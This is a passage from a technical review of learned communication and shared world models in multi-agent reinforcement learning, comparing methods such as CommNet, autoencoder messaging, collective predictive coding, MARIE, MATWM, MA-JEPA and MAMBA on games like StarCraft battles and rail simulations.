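One test draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each must pull a different one of five levers. Each agent knows only its own identity number. CommNet's agents trained with reward pulled 94% of the possible distinct levers, against 59% for agents without messages. The gap exaggerates the value of messages, because the agents without them did worse than five agents choosing at random, who would average $1 - (4/5)^5$, or 67%.

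The results on a traffic junction are more convincing. Cars that see only the cells next to them must cross the junction, and an episode fails if any two collide. With the simplest networks, cars without messages failed in 20.6% of episodes, cars that chose discrete symbols as actions in 15.8%, and CommNet's cars in 2.2%. On a harder map with four junctions, the failure rates were 26.9% without messages and 22.5% with CommNet, a difference within the spread between training runs.

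Both DIAL and CommNet pass gradients between agents, so they need centralised training.

### What reward leaves out

Rewarding agents for success tends to remove needless messages, but it doesn't reliably create useful ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many of the messages their cars sent were close to zero, even though the hidden states behind them varied a lot. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small wheeled robots whose controllers came from an evolutionary search. The robots had to find food, and when they had a compass that pointed to it, signalling disappeared completely. Without the compass, they developed a useful signal in two out of three runs. In the rest they solved the task without one, probably because signalling and responding are each useless without the other.

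A builder can make the economy explicit by charging for information. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw each message from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They penalise its divergence from a fixed Gaussian that is the same for every observation and so carries no information:

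$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_d \left( \frac{\mu_d^2 + \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_0^2} \right)$$

Here $d$ indexes the numbers in the message and $\sigma_0$ is the width of the fixed Gaussian. The penalty, averaged over observations, is an upper limit on how much information the message carries. Training then keeps information in the message only where gradients from the reward-based loss outweigh those from the penalty.

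Duan and colleagues treat $\sigma_0$ as a control on capacity, but a sender can offset a smaller $\sigma_0$ by scaling down its messages. For $\mu_d = 5$ and $\sigma_d = 1$, lowering $\sigma_0$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty from 12.5 nats to about 1,297. If the sender then shrinks both $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ tenfold, the penalty returns to 12.5, and the message is just as readable once the receiver rescales it. The paper's floor of 0.01 on $\sigma_d$ is too low to prevent this. The weight on the penalty probably limits capacity more than $\sigma_0$ does.

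The main tests of the method used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each agent controls one unit with limited sight against the game's built-in opponent. The method performed comparably to or better than existing methods while sending 67–83% fewer numbers per message. The gains were large when a message was only 5% of the size of an observation, and roughly zero when messages could be much larger. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) builds on the same principle, with a training target that makes messages keep the parts of an observation that predict reward and drop the rest.

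All of this assumes that some agent's reward depends on the message and that the training signal reaches the sender. So a method like RIAL can't train the unrewarded watcher in CatchApple.

### Describing what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, removed reward from the sender's side altogether. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs the input from the compressed version. In their system each agent turns its image into a list of 128 features $\phi(o^i)$, compresses the features into a short string of discrete symbols $m^i$, and tries to rebuild them from that string. The loss is

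$$\mathcal{L}^i_{\text{AE}} = \left\| \phi(o^i) - \hat\phi(m^i) \right\|^2$$

where $\hat\phi(m^i)$ is the reconstruction. The agent broadcasts the string. Receivers learn to use it through their own rewards, much as they would learn to use another sensor.

This avoids the standoff in RIAL, because the sender's code carries information about the world before anyone listens. It also suits decentralised training, since no gradient passes between agents and each has its own parameters. But two agents may use different symbols for the same thing, so the receiver has to learn each sender's code separately.

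Lin and colleagues compared this with agents that had no channel and with agents that chose messages as actions. They also tried giving the latter extra incentives to signal and to listen. In the image game, two agents must each name the kind of object in the other's picture. In the door game, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the search game, three agents look for a goal, and the score is the number of steps until all of them reach it.

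| | Image game (reward) | Door game (reward) | Search game (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Message as action | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Message as action, extra incentives | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

The autoencoder did best on every task, though its score of 0.35 in the image game is far below the maximum of 1. The comparison leaves out DIAL and CommNet, which break the rule that agents learn separately. So the table shows that training agents to describe what they see works better than trial and error when gradients can't pass between agents.

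### The message as a shared hidden variable

Autoencoding worked, but Lin and colleagues had no theory of why a description of one agent's view should help the group. Collective predictive coding (CPC) provides one. It treats the whole group as a single generative model in which the messages are hidden variables that explain everyone's observations. Learning to communicate then means inferring those variables together.

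*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) describes one way to do the inference, a naming game. A speaker proposes a symbol, and the listener accepts or rejects it by comparing how probable its own observation is under the new symbol and under its current one. If the new symbol makes the observation half as probable, the listener accepts it half the time. Over many rounds, with the agents swapping roles, the game approximates the correct joint inference. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that the same game could coordinate actions as well as names. But this kind of sampling is awkward to combine with neural networks.

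In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) replace the sampling with a variational bound that ordinary gradient methods can optimise. Their framework, MARL-CPC, has a static objective, which covers a single time step and has no memory.

The joint model says that the messages come first and the observations follow from them. With $\mathbf{m} = (m^1, \dots, m^n)$, where each $m^i$ is one of $K$ symbols,

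$$p(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{m}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(m^i)\; p_{\theta^i}(o^i \mid \mathbf{m})$$

Here $p(m^i)$ is a fixed prior over symbols, and $p_{\theta^i}(o^i \mid \mathbf{m})$ is agent $i$'s decoder, which predicts the agent's own observation from everybody's messages. In practice an agent sees its observation first and then picks a message, so each agent also has an encoder $q_{\phi^i}(m^i \mid o^i)$. The encoders together define

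$$q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_{\phi^i}(m^i \mid o^i)$$

Training should make the observations probable under the model. That probability is a sum over all joint messages, which is expensive to compute for many agents. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average over messages that the agents actually send:

$$\ln p(\mathbf{o}) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o})} \left[ \frac{p(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{m})}{q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o})} \right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o})} \left[ \ln \frac{p(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{m})}{q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o})} \right]$$

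The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, which is the negative of the variational free energy.

Both the model and the encoders are products over agents, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over agents. The bound therefore splits into one term for each:

$$\ln p(\mathbf{o}) \geq \sum_{i=1}^{n} J^i, \qquad J^i = \mathbb{E}_{q(\mathbf{m} \mid \mathbf{o})} \left[ \ln p_{\theta^i}(o^i \mid \mathbf{m}) \right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[ q_{\phi^i}(m^i \mid o^i) \,\|\, p(m^i) \right]$$

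Agent $i$ can compute $J^i$ from its own observation, its own networks and the messages it has received, without needing another agent's observation or reward.

The terms are not fully independent, however. Agent $j$'s decoder reads $m^i$, so the bound as a whole would also train agent $i$'s encoder to help agent $j$ predict what $j$ sees. Yoshida and Taniguchi cut this link with a stop-gradient on other agents' messages. When agent $i$ trains, its own message enters the decoder as

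$$\tilde m^i = m^i + \ln q_{\phi^i}(m^i \mid o^i) - \mathrm{sg}\left[ \ln q_{\phi^i}(m^i \mid o^i) \right]$$

The last two terms cancel, so the value is still $m^i$, but the gradient of the first logarithm trains the encoder. The other messages are treated as constants, so each agent improves its own part of the bound and no encoder learns from another agent's reconstruction error.

The cut makes no difference when the agents see unrelated things, because $m^i$ couldn't help $j$ predict its own observation anyway. When their views overlap, the cut means agent $i$ gets no credit for telling $j$ about something both can see, although $i$ may still reduce the KL term by leaving out what $j$ has already sent.

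The autoencoder method is the special case in which $J^i$ has no KL term and each decoder reads only its own agent's message, so that $p_{\theta^i}(o^i \mid \mathbf{m})$ becomes $p_{\theta^i}(o^i \mid m^i)$. $J^i$ is then the log-probability of the observation given the agent's own message. For a Gaussian decoder of fixed width, this is the negative squared error, up to a scale and a constant. Lin and colleagues apply the loss to the image features instead of the raw observation, but the form is the same.

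The theory doesn't guarantee informative messages. Suppose an agent sees LEFT or RIGHT with equal probability and has five symbols with a flat prior. If its decoder predicts the observation as one of two options, ignoring the message gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. No code can do better, because the bound can't exceed the log-probability of the data. If the decoder instead predicts two separate binary digits, (1, 0) for LEFT and (0, 1) for RIGHT, ignoring the message gives a loss of 1.39 nats, while a code with two symbols for LEFT and three for RIGHT gives an average loss of 0.71. So whether the objective favours informative messages depends on how well the decoder can predict without them. A smaller weight on the KL term also favours them.

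### A game where the sender gains nothing

Yoshida and Taniguchi tested the idea on a bandit, a task that ends after each agent makes one choice. The state is LEFT or RIGHT with equal probability. One agent sees it and the other sees nothing. Each agent can send one of five symbols before choosing LEFT or RIGHT, and each earns 1 for a correct choice and −0.1 for a wrong one.

The informed agent earns 1 whether or not it talks. An uninformed agent that guesses expects

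$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) = 0.45$$

so the pair expects 1.45 without messages and 2.0 if the state gets across. One bit is worth 0.55 to the pair and nothing to the agent that has it.

The policies read the messages, but no gradient from reward reaches the encoders. After 30,000 episodes, CPC agents came close to the total of about 2.0 reached by agents that received each other's observations directly. Message-as-action agents stayed at the level of agents with no channel. The informed agent's reward here is the same whatever it sends, so its learning signal for messages is always zero, whereas in Foerster and colleagues' tiny task the sender's signal was zero only until a code existed. Even if the other agent happened to read the symbols correctly, the sender would have no reason to keep using them consistently.

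In the cooperative variant, both agents earn 1 if both are right and −0.1 otherwise. Suppose the uninformed agent chooses LEFT 60% of the time after symbol 1 and 40% after symbol 2. When the state is LEFT, an informed agent that chooses correctly earns 0.56 on average after sending symbol 1 and 0.34 after sending symbol 2. It therefore learns to prefer symbol 1, which strengthens the uninformed agent's tendency to choose LEFT after that symbol. Message-as-action agents did learn to communicate in this variant, but they took longer than CPC agents and ended with lower rewards, probably because they had to learn to send and read messages at the same time.

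The bandit is a fair test of whether a code can emerge without a shared reward, and CPC passes it. It is an easy test of what goes into the code, because the sender has only one bit to send and five symbols to send it with. Yoshida and Taniguchi found the same ranking in Observer, where the agent that sees the reward's location never earns anything. Neither experiment included DIAL, which might well have taught the informed agent to communicate, because its sender learns from the gradient of the receiver's error and not from its own reward. This would require centralised training.

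### What prediction wastes and gives away

Training a sender to describe its observation doesn't teach it which parts matter for the task. Suppose that in the prize game, agent A sees one of four equally likely wallpaper patterns as well as the prize's row, and can send two bits. A message that gives the pattern improves the log-probability of the observation exactly as much as one that gives the row. If the wallpaper covers more of the image, a squared-error loss will favour sending the pattern. The team then wins a quarter of the time, whereas sending the row would let it win every time. Training the messages on reward would soon correct this mistake, provided that the agents started to learn at all.

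A larger channel hides the problem. The small grids in these experiments also contain little irrelevant information, whereas a robot's camera images contain a lot.

Static messages also leave out what the sender remembers, which is why Takayama and colleagues moved CPC into a world model.

Prediction-trained agents also share what they see with everyone, including rivals. If the agents in the bandit competed for a prize of 1, split when both choose correctly, an informed agent would expect 0.75 against a rival that guesses and 0.5 against one that knows the state. A CPC agent would still send the state, because its reward doesn't influence its messages. An agent that learned its messages from reward would have a reason to keep quiet or lie. Yoshida and Taniguchi restrict their method to agents that don't directly compete. Lin and colleagues list indiscriminate disclosure as a limitation of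 their method and warn that adversaries could use better communication to mislead other agents. Neither team ran an experiment with rivals.

Reward training can also fail when agents' interests diverge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that senders may then pass on only what helps them, and receivers stop paying attention. So competitors trained on reward may stop communicating, while those trained on prediction may reveal information that they would do better to hide. When interests are mixed, prediction looks better if the agents have little to lose by being open, and reward looks better otherwise.

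### Using both signals

Much work from 2025 and 2026 combines a reward-based loss with a prediction loss. Usually the reward-based loss trains the messages by sending gradients through the communication channel, as in DIAL, and a separately weighted prediction loss keeps the messages informative about the environment.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for teams of 20 to 100 agents. In the version of their system, ExpoComm, that uses the least communication, each agent sends to one other agent per step, and agents pass information on through the team. Their extra loss is the error in predicting the environment's whole state from a single agent's message. Where the simulator doesn't provide the state, they train messages from the same moment to resemble one another and to differ from messages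 sent at distant times.

On one maintenance-planning task with 50 agents, this version of ExpoComm scored 43.8, against 24.8 for the same learning method without messages. On another, the scores were 64.7 and 62.5, so messages helped much more on the first task. When Li and colleagues removed the extra loss, performance fell in some tasks, and they concluded that messages trained without it can harm decisions.

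Predicting the state is a broader target than CPC's because each message has to reflect what the whole team knows. Unlike CPC, it also requires the true state during training.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) trains messages using gradients from the receivers' networks and an additional network that tries to predict the sender's own action from each message. This favours information that bears on the sender's decisions, so details such as wallpaper would get little weight. Removing the additional network slowed learning or lowered the win rate on grid games, SMAC and simulated football. Giving the prediction loss a weight of 0.1 was safe in most tasks, but larger weights combined with heavy pruning of messages could cause a sharp drop in performance.

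*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction to help choose what to send. The code is fixed, since a message is the sender's observation with the less important entries set to zero. A scoring network ranks the entries, and its training takes account of the reward loss and two prediction tasks. One task is to rebuild the full state from the received messages, and the other is to infer which joint action led from one moment to the next. The entries that help with these goals are kept. This is one answer to the problem of irrelevant detail, but the method needs the true state during training.

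Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, first train the encoder on prediction and alignment losses alone. They then add reinforcement learning and raise the weight of the prediction and alignment losses as control improves, to stop the two signals from interfering early on. The agents don't pass explicit messages to one another while they act, so the reported gains in a simulated warehouse are better evidence for the training schedule than for communication.

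Lin and colleagues found interference when they added a reward-trained message policy on top of the autoencoder. Performance fell in the image and door games and stayed about the same in the search game. Other combined methods improved performance, but the reward signal reached the sender differently. Lin and colleagues' agents each learned separately and had to find good messages by trial and error, while Li's and Zhu's teams trained centrally and sent gradients back from the receivers. Adding reward to prediction probably helps when the reward arrives as a gradient and hurts when it arrives as a noisy score for each message, although nobody has compared the two on the same tasks. A builder who can't pass gradients between agents should probably start with prediction alone.

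## Sharing one model, in training only or also in action

Agents that train together can share observations and gradients freely, but once deployed they may have only a slow radio link or none. Designers of the team's world model therefore have to decide which parts of it receive every agent's information, and whether any of that sharing continues after training.

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) notes that existing world models usually take one agent's point of view and treat the other agents as part of the environment. It argues that a multi-agent model should take in every agent's actions and predict their joint effect.

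### Small battles in StarCraft

Most of the evidence comes from SMAC, which has 23 battle scenarios named after the armies in them. In 8m, eight Marines fight eight Marines, and in 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Each agent observes the position, type, health and shields of the units it can see, and it can move, stop or attack a particular enemy. The team's score is the percentage of battles it wins.

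Some actions may be illegal at a given moment, such as attacking an enemy that is out of range. The game supplies a list of legal actions, but the policy trains in imagination without the game, so the world model has to predict the list as well. If it gets this wrong, the policy practises moves that it can't make in the game.

Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, can solve every scenario with enough data. World-model research therefore limits agents to between 50,000 and 500,000 steps in the real game. The resulting win rates mostly measure how quickly a team learns, so a team that scores 0% might have won after ten million steps.

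### One model of the whole team

The most direct approach is to treat the team as a single agent. One model takes in every agent's observations and actions and predicts the next joint state, so it can account for what teammates do.

The problem is that the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Two agents with 70 actions each, as in the scenario 2c_vs_64zg, have 4,900 joint actions, while eight agents with 14 actions each have about 1.5 billion. The network's input grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the training data cover a shrinking share of the joint actions, and the model has to extrapolate to the rest.

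Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this on SMAC teams of two to seven agents in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*. They compared their system, MARIE, with a version that modelled the joint dynamics directly. The joint version learned about as fast as MARIE with two agents, but much more slowly with more than three. It also had at least four times as many parameters and took more than twice as long to compute the same number of steps.

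A joint model also causes trouble if the agents have to act separately. As Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *MA-JEPA*, a policy trained on the joint state learns to use information that it won't have when it acts.

### One model for each agent

At the other extreme, each agent has its own world model, which receives only that agent's observations and actions. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) includes a baseline of this kind, IDreamer, which gives every agent a copy of DreamerV3. The copies share parameters to speed up training, but no copy receives another agent's observations.

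Kaplowitz and colleagues give a simple example of what such a model can't predict. In SMAC, whether an enemy survives the next step depends on how many units attack it. Suppose the enemy has 10 health left and each attack removes 6. Two attacks kill it, but one leaves it with 4. If a model knows only that its own agent is attacking, and has seen the teammate join in half the time, the best it can do is predict a 50% chance that the enemy dies. More data won't improve this prediction, and it becomes wrong once the teammate changes how often it attacks. The failure is not always this bad, because an agent that can see its teammate may be able to guess the teammate's next action.

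Toledo and Prorok designed a task in which independent models are bound to do badly. In the Sequential Estimate Game, each of four agents sees a private number $s^i$ between 0 and 1. Random links connect some of the agents and stay fixed for an episode of five steps. Each agent has to choose which of four equal intervals contains its target,

$$y^i = 2\left(0.3\,(s^i - 0.5) + 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}^i|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}^i} (s^j - 0.5)\right) + 0.5$$

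where $\mathcal{N}^i$ is the set of agents linked to agent $i$. Suppose an agent's own number is 0.5 and it has one neighbour. If the neighbour's number is 0.3, the target is 0.22, in the lowest interval. If the neighbour's number is 0.7, the target is 0.78, in the highest. The agent's own number is the same in both cases.

CoDreamer, Toledo and Prorok's system with messages, came close to the best possible score, and its prediction errors were much lower than IDreamer's. IDreamer still beat IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO independently. Toledo and Prorok suspect that IDreamer had learned to play well whenever an agent has no neighbours. If the links are independent, that can't be the whole explanation, because each link exists with probability 0.6 and an agent would have no neighbours in only $0.4^3$, or about 6%, of episodes. Each agent's next number also depends on its neighbours' previous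 ones, so a model with memory may have inferred something about those earlier numbers.

In less extreme tasks, independent models get worse gradually as teams grow. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of MARIE that pools information between agents, the three-agent team in 3s_vs_3z did about as well as before, but larger teams did clearly worse.

### Pooling in training only

MARIE gives each agent a local model of its own situation and, during training only, adds a summary of the whole team.

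1. An encoder turns agent $i$'s observation into 16 vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512. The observation is now a string of 16 tokens, $x^i_{t,1}, \dots, x^i_{t,16}$, each of which is the number of a codebook entry. A decoder learns to rebuild the observation from them.
2. A Perceiver, which is a network that compresses a long sequence into a short one, reads the 16 tokens and the action of every agent. It produces one summary vector for each agent: $(g^1_t, \dots, g^n_t) = f(x^1_t, a^1_t, \dots, x^n_t, a^n_t)$.
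3. A Transformer, which is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence by weighing the items before it, reads agent $i$'s own history. Each step contributes 18 items to the history, which are the 16 tokens, the action and the summary. The Transformer predicts the next observation one token at a time, $p(x^i_{t+1,k} \mid x^i_{\le t}, a^i_{\le t}, g^i_{\le t}, x^i_{t+1,<k})$, as well as the reward and whether the episode continues. All the agents use the same Transformer.
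4. Imagination starts from a stored set of observations, one for each agent. Each policy reads its agent's rebuilt observation and chooses an action, the Perceiver summarises the team, and the Transformer generates the next tokens. This repeats for 5 to 15 steps, with fewer for large teams so that training fits on one graphics card. The critic sees all the agents' imagined observations.
5. After training, an agent runs only the encoder, the decoder and a small policy network. It encodes and rebuilds each real observation so that the policy gets the same slightly lossy input that it got in imagination.

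In the example of the wounded enemy, the summary can include the teammate's attack, so the enemy dies in imagination when it should. During real play, the policy doesn't receive the teammate's chosen action, but it was trained on the correct outcomes.

Local sequences also take much less computation than a joint one. Attention, the main operation in a Transformer, compares every item in a sequence with every other. For seven agents and eight steps, a joint sequence of the same tokens and actions has $7 \times 17 \times 8 = 952$ items, which require about 906,000 comparisons. Seven local sequences of $18 \times 8 = 144$ items require about 145,000, or a sixth as many, and the Perceiver adds little to that.

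The codebook matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues tried the simpler method of sorting each number in an observation into one of 512 ranges, which gives one token per number. This worked about as well as the codebook only in a scenario where an observation has close to 16 numbers. Longer observations produced longer sequences, which slowed learning.

MARIE's policy is light but has a short memory. In most scenarios it reads only the last five observations, because the Transformer that held the longer history doesn't run after training.

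Zhang and colleagues tested MARIE on 13 SMAC scenarios, running each method four times and reporting the median win rate. Their comparison included MAMBA, Egorov and Shpilman's system, whose agents do exchange messages while they play. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Scenario | Steps in the real game | MARIE | MAMBA | Best method without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 100,000 | 89.1 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
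| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 63.6 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| MMM | 100,000 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 88.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 200,000 | 88.6 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 23.6 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 47.1 | 21.1 | 0.0 |

MARIE beat MAMBA in 12 of the 13 scenarios, with an average win rate of 77% against MAMBA's 61%. The exception was MMM, where both lost to QPLEX, a method that learns values for each agent's actions and combines them into a value for the team. Zhang and colleagues suspect that MMM rewards short-term cooperation, so imagining long futures helps little there.

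The result on 3s_vs_5z is the most striking but also the least certain. Its standard deviation was 39 points, and Zhang and colleagues used a different reward loss there because the outcome was sensitive to that choice.

MARIE beats MAMBA without using messages, but the two systems differ in much more than that. MARIE has a Transformer where MAMBA has a recurrent network, and on 3s_vs_5z MARIE's prediction errors grew much more slowly as it imagined further ahead. SMAC may also not require messages. The comparison is therefore good evidence that pooling in training can be enough for SMAC, but weak evidence about tasks where teammates see very different things.

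### Predicting teammates

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) describes MATWM, a system in which agents predict their teammates' actions without receiving messages from them. Each agent encodes its own observation as a latent state $z^i_t$, and a shared Transformer turns the agent's history of latent states and actions into $h^i_t$. A second Transformer, the teammate predictor, uses the same agent's latent states to predict the probability of each action for each teammate. Its training targets are the teammates' recorded actions. The policy takes $z^i_t$, $h^i_t$ and the predicted probabilities as input.

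Each agent imagines the future separately, and its teammates exist there only as part of the predicted observations and as outputs of the predictor. Deihim and colleagues chose this partly to save memory. They also worried that in a joint imagination, an agent might come to rely on information about its teammates that it couldn't have in the real game. Two agents' imagined futures soon contradict each other, so no agent's critic can read its teammates' imagined states.

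The predictions go to the policy and the critic. The part of the model that predicts the next latent state still receives only its own agent's latent states and actions, so the uncertainty about the wounded enemy remains, although the policy has better information about whether the teammate will attack.

An agent that treats teammates this way has a problem when their policies change, so Deihim and colleagues train the world model mostly on recent episodes. The team's performance still sometimes dips during training, and the researchers suspect that the model falls behind when the policies change quickly.

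MATWM was tested on 12 SMAC scenarios with fewer steps than usual: 50,000 for nine easy scenarios and 200,000 for three hard ones. Its win rates averaged 61.1%, against 57.1% for MARIE, 45.4% for MAMBA and 24.3% for the best method without a world model. MATWM beat MARIE in nine scenarios and lost in three, but the gap between them is small given four runs each and standard deviations of more than 20 points in several scenarios. MATWM's lead over the methods without a world model is much larger.

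Removing the teammate predictor lowered the win rate from 83% to 65% on 3m and from 65% to 0% on 8m. The second result probably overstates what the predictor adds, because in the same study QMIX, which has no world model, won 60% of the battles on 8m with the same number of steps. Either a model that mispredicts teammates can be worse than no model, or the other settings suited only the complete system. In Cooperative Pong, a game with two paddles and one ball, the predictor made no real difference, presumably because each player mainly needs to watch the ball.

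Deihim and colleagues also tested MATWM on games with image observations, including one with 20 agents, where it did far better than methods without world models. Toledo and Prorok had trained CoDreamer on images the year before, although Deihim and colleagues describe MATWM as the first multi-agent world model to learn from images.

### Keeping the agent's own model

MARIE drops the dynamics model after training, and MATWM's agents never imagine together. MA-JEPA, by Kaplowitz and colleagues, combines joint imagination with a local model that keeps running after training. Each agent has its own latent state in two parts, $h^i_t$ and $z^i_t$, much like an RSSM's, but a Transformer carries the memory. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a list of learned features, and the posterior combines the embedding with $h^i_t$ to infer $z^i_t$.

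In imagination there is no observation to encode. A joint predictor, which sees all the agents' latent states and actions, supplies the missing embedding for each agent:

$$\hat e^i_{t+1} = J(h^1_t, z^1_t, a^1_t, \dots, h^n_t, z^n_t, a^n_t)_i, \qquad \hat z^i_{t+1} \sim q(z^i_{t+1} \mid \hat h^i_{t+1}, \hat e^i_{t+1})$$

The posterior $q$ is the same network that the agent will use in the real game. The policy therefore learns from latent states built the same way as in the real game, even though the joint predictor uses information from the whole team. After training, the joint predictor is no longer used, and each agent keeps its own memory.

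MA-JEPA also learns without reconstructing observations. It predicts the embeddings of future observations, so it doesn't have to model details that matter only for reconstruction. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every observation the same embedding, so the training loss includes a term that keeps the embeddings spread out.

Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA on eight SMAC scenarios with DMAWM, another world model from 2026, and with three methods that have no world model. MA-JEPA had or tied for the highest average win rate in four scenarios. Its average over all eight was 84%, about level with DMAWM's 86%. Both did much better than the methods without a world model in all but the easiest few scenarios. MA-JEPA trailed DMAWM most on 3s_vs_4z, where it won 74% of games and DMAWM won 96%. To win there, agents have to hit, retreat and return many times, and Kaplowitz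 and colleagues suspect that this pattern lasts longer than the futures their model simulates.

This comparison did not include MARIE or MAMBA, and results from separate papers are hard to compare. On 2s3z after 100,000 steps, MAPPO won 3% of battles in Egorov and Shpilman's tests, 31% in Zhang and colleagues' and 8% in Kaplowitz and colleagues'. But on some maps, MA-JEPA and DMAWM beat MARIE by much more than that. On MMM, they both won about 90% of battles with the same number of steps that gave MARIE 25%, and on 2c_vs_64zg they won more than 75% where MARIE won 24%. The 2026 models therefore probably learn SMAC faster, and MA-JEPA does so without any messages during play.

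### Sending the latent state

MAMBA, the system that Egorov and Shpilman built, starts from DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. It links the agents' world models while they act as well as in training. Each agent broadcasts its latent state from the previous step, so the message is simply $m^j_{t-1} = z^j_{t-1}$. Each agent then updates its own model in three operations:

$$g^i_t = \text{Attention}\left(\{(z^j_{t-1}, a^j_{t-1})\}_{j=1}^{n}\right)_i, \qquad h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, g^i_t), \qquad z^i_t \sim q(z^i_t \mid h^i_t, o^i_t)$$

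The attention block, a three-layer Transformer, takes in the latent state and action of every agent and gives agent $i$ a weighted combination of them. The recurrent update feeds this into agent $i$'s memory, and the rest of the step follows the ordinary RSSM. The agents exchange latent states in imagination too, so the policy trains with the same kind of messages it will receive when the agents act.

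What a teammate sees reaches agent $i$ one step late. This hardly matters for a falling object, since the world model can predict where the object will be a step later, but it might matter for a sudden event.

The latent state consists of 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 values. Specifying one value takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, so the message takes

$$32 \times \log_2 32 = 160 \text{ bits}$$

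If the agents sent their memories $h$ instead, and $h$ held 256 numbers of 32 bits (256 is the size of MAMBA's hidden layers on SMAC), each message would take 8,192 bits, about 50 times as many. The 160 bits are the most a message can convey, and it conveys less when some values are much more common than others. This limit is still far above the two bits that the prize game needed from each agent.

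Egorov and Shpilman assume that agents can see one another's actions, so the 160 bits don't include them. If agents couldn't, each would also have to send its own action, which takes up to seven more bits in 2c_vs_64zg, where there are 70 actions.

Predicting each agent's next latent state separately creates a difficulty. In one agent's imagined future the enemy may die while in its teammate's it survives. The exact solution is to predict the agents' states in order, each one conditioned on those before it, but this is slow and the agents would no longer be able to act independently. Egorov and Shpilman instead add a loss that rewards the model when a network can work out agent $i$'s last action from its latent state:

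$$\mathcal{L}^i_{\text{info}} = -\ln p(a^i_{t-1} \mid h^i_t, z^i_t)$$

This loss pushes each latent state to depend mainly on its own agent's actions, so the states conflict less when the model predicts them separately. In a test on trains (described below), removing the loss made the results clearly worse.

MAMBA trains its messages through prediction, as the autoencoder and CPC methods do, so the messages describe the sender's situation regardless of its goals. Egorov and Shpilman therefore limit MAMBA to cooperative teams.

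### What MAMBA gains, and where the gain shrinks

On SMAC, Egorov and Shpilman allowed 100,000 steps for easy scenarios, 200,000 for hard ones and 500,000 for very hard ones. MAMBA had the highest win rate in 22 of the 23 scenarios. It won 85% of battles on 1c3s5z, where the next best method won 32%, and 44% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where no other method won any. In two of the hardest scenarios, its win rate was the highest but only 1%.

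MAPPO beat MAMBA in the remaining scenario, bane_vs_bane, by 93% to 39%. Team size alone doesn't explain that result, since bane_vs_bane has 24 agents and MAMBA beat MAPPO by 27% to 2% in 25m, which has 25.

It is hard to say how much of MAMBA's advantage comes from messages, because Egorov and Shpilman removed several other components to see which mattered but didn't test MAMBA without messages. CommNet, which also shares information between agents while they act but has no world model, did worse than MAPPO almost everywhere. So messages without imagination didn't help in this setting, and most of MAMBA's advantage probably comes from the imagined practice.

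Their second test was Flatland, a simulation of trains on a rail network. Each agent is a train that has to reach its destination without a collision, and the map changes every episode. Trains exchange messages only with neighbours on the track. The baseline, which won the reinforcement learning track of a 2020 competition, uses PPO and already lets the trains communicate. The score is the percentage of trains that arrive.

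| Trains | Steps allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 | MAMBA does well while the competition entry still needs more data |
| 10 | 1 million | MAMBA is well ahead, but by less in terms of data needed |
| 15 | 1.5 million | MAMBA learns more slowly and ends about level |

Egorov and Shpilman attribute MAMBA's weaker results with more trains to the growing difficulty of the model's task, since it has to predict the next state of every train. They also suspect that MAMBA's noisy latent states are harder to learn from than raw observations. However, the largest task also had a bigger map and rarer breakdowns, so the number of trains isn't the only possible cause. They also chose MAMBA's training settings by a search on the five-train task and reused them for the others, which would favour MAMBA on the task where it did best. MAMBA's advantage on a small team may therefore not carry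 over to a large one without a larger model or new settings.

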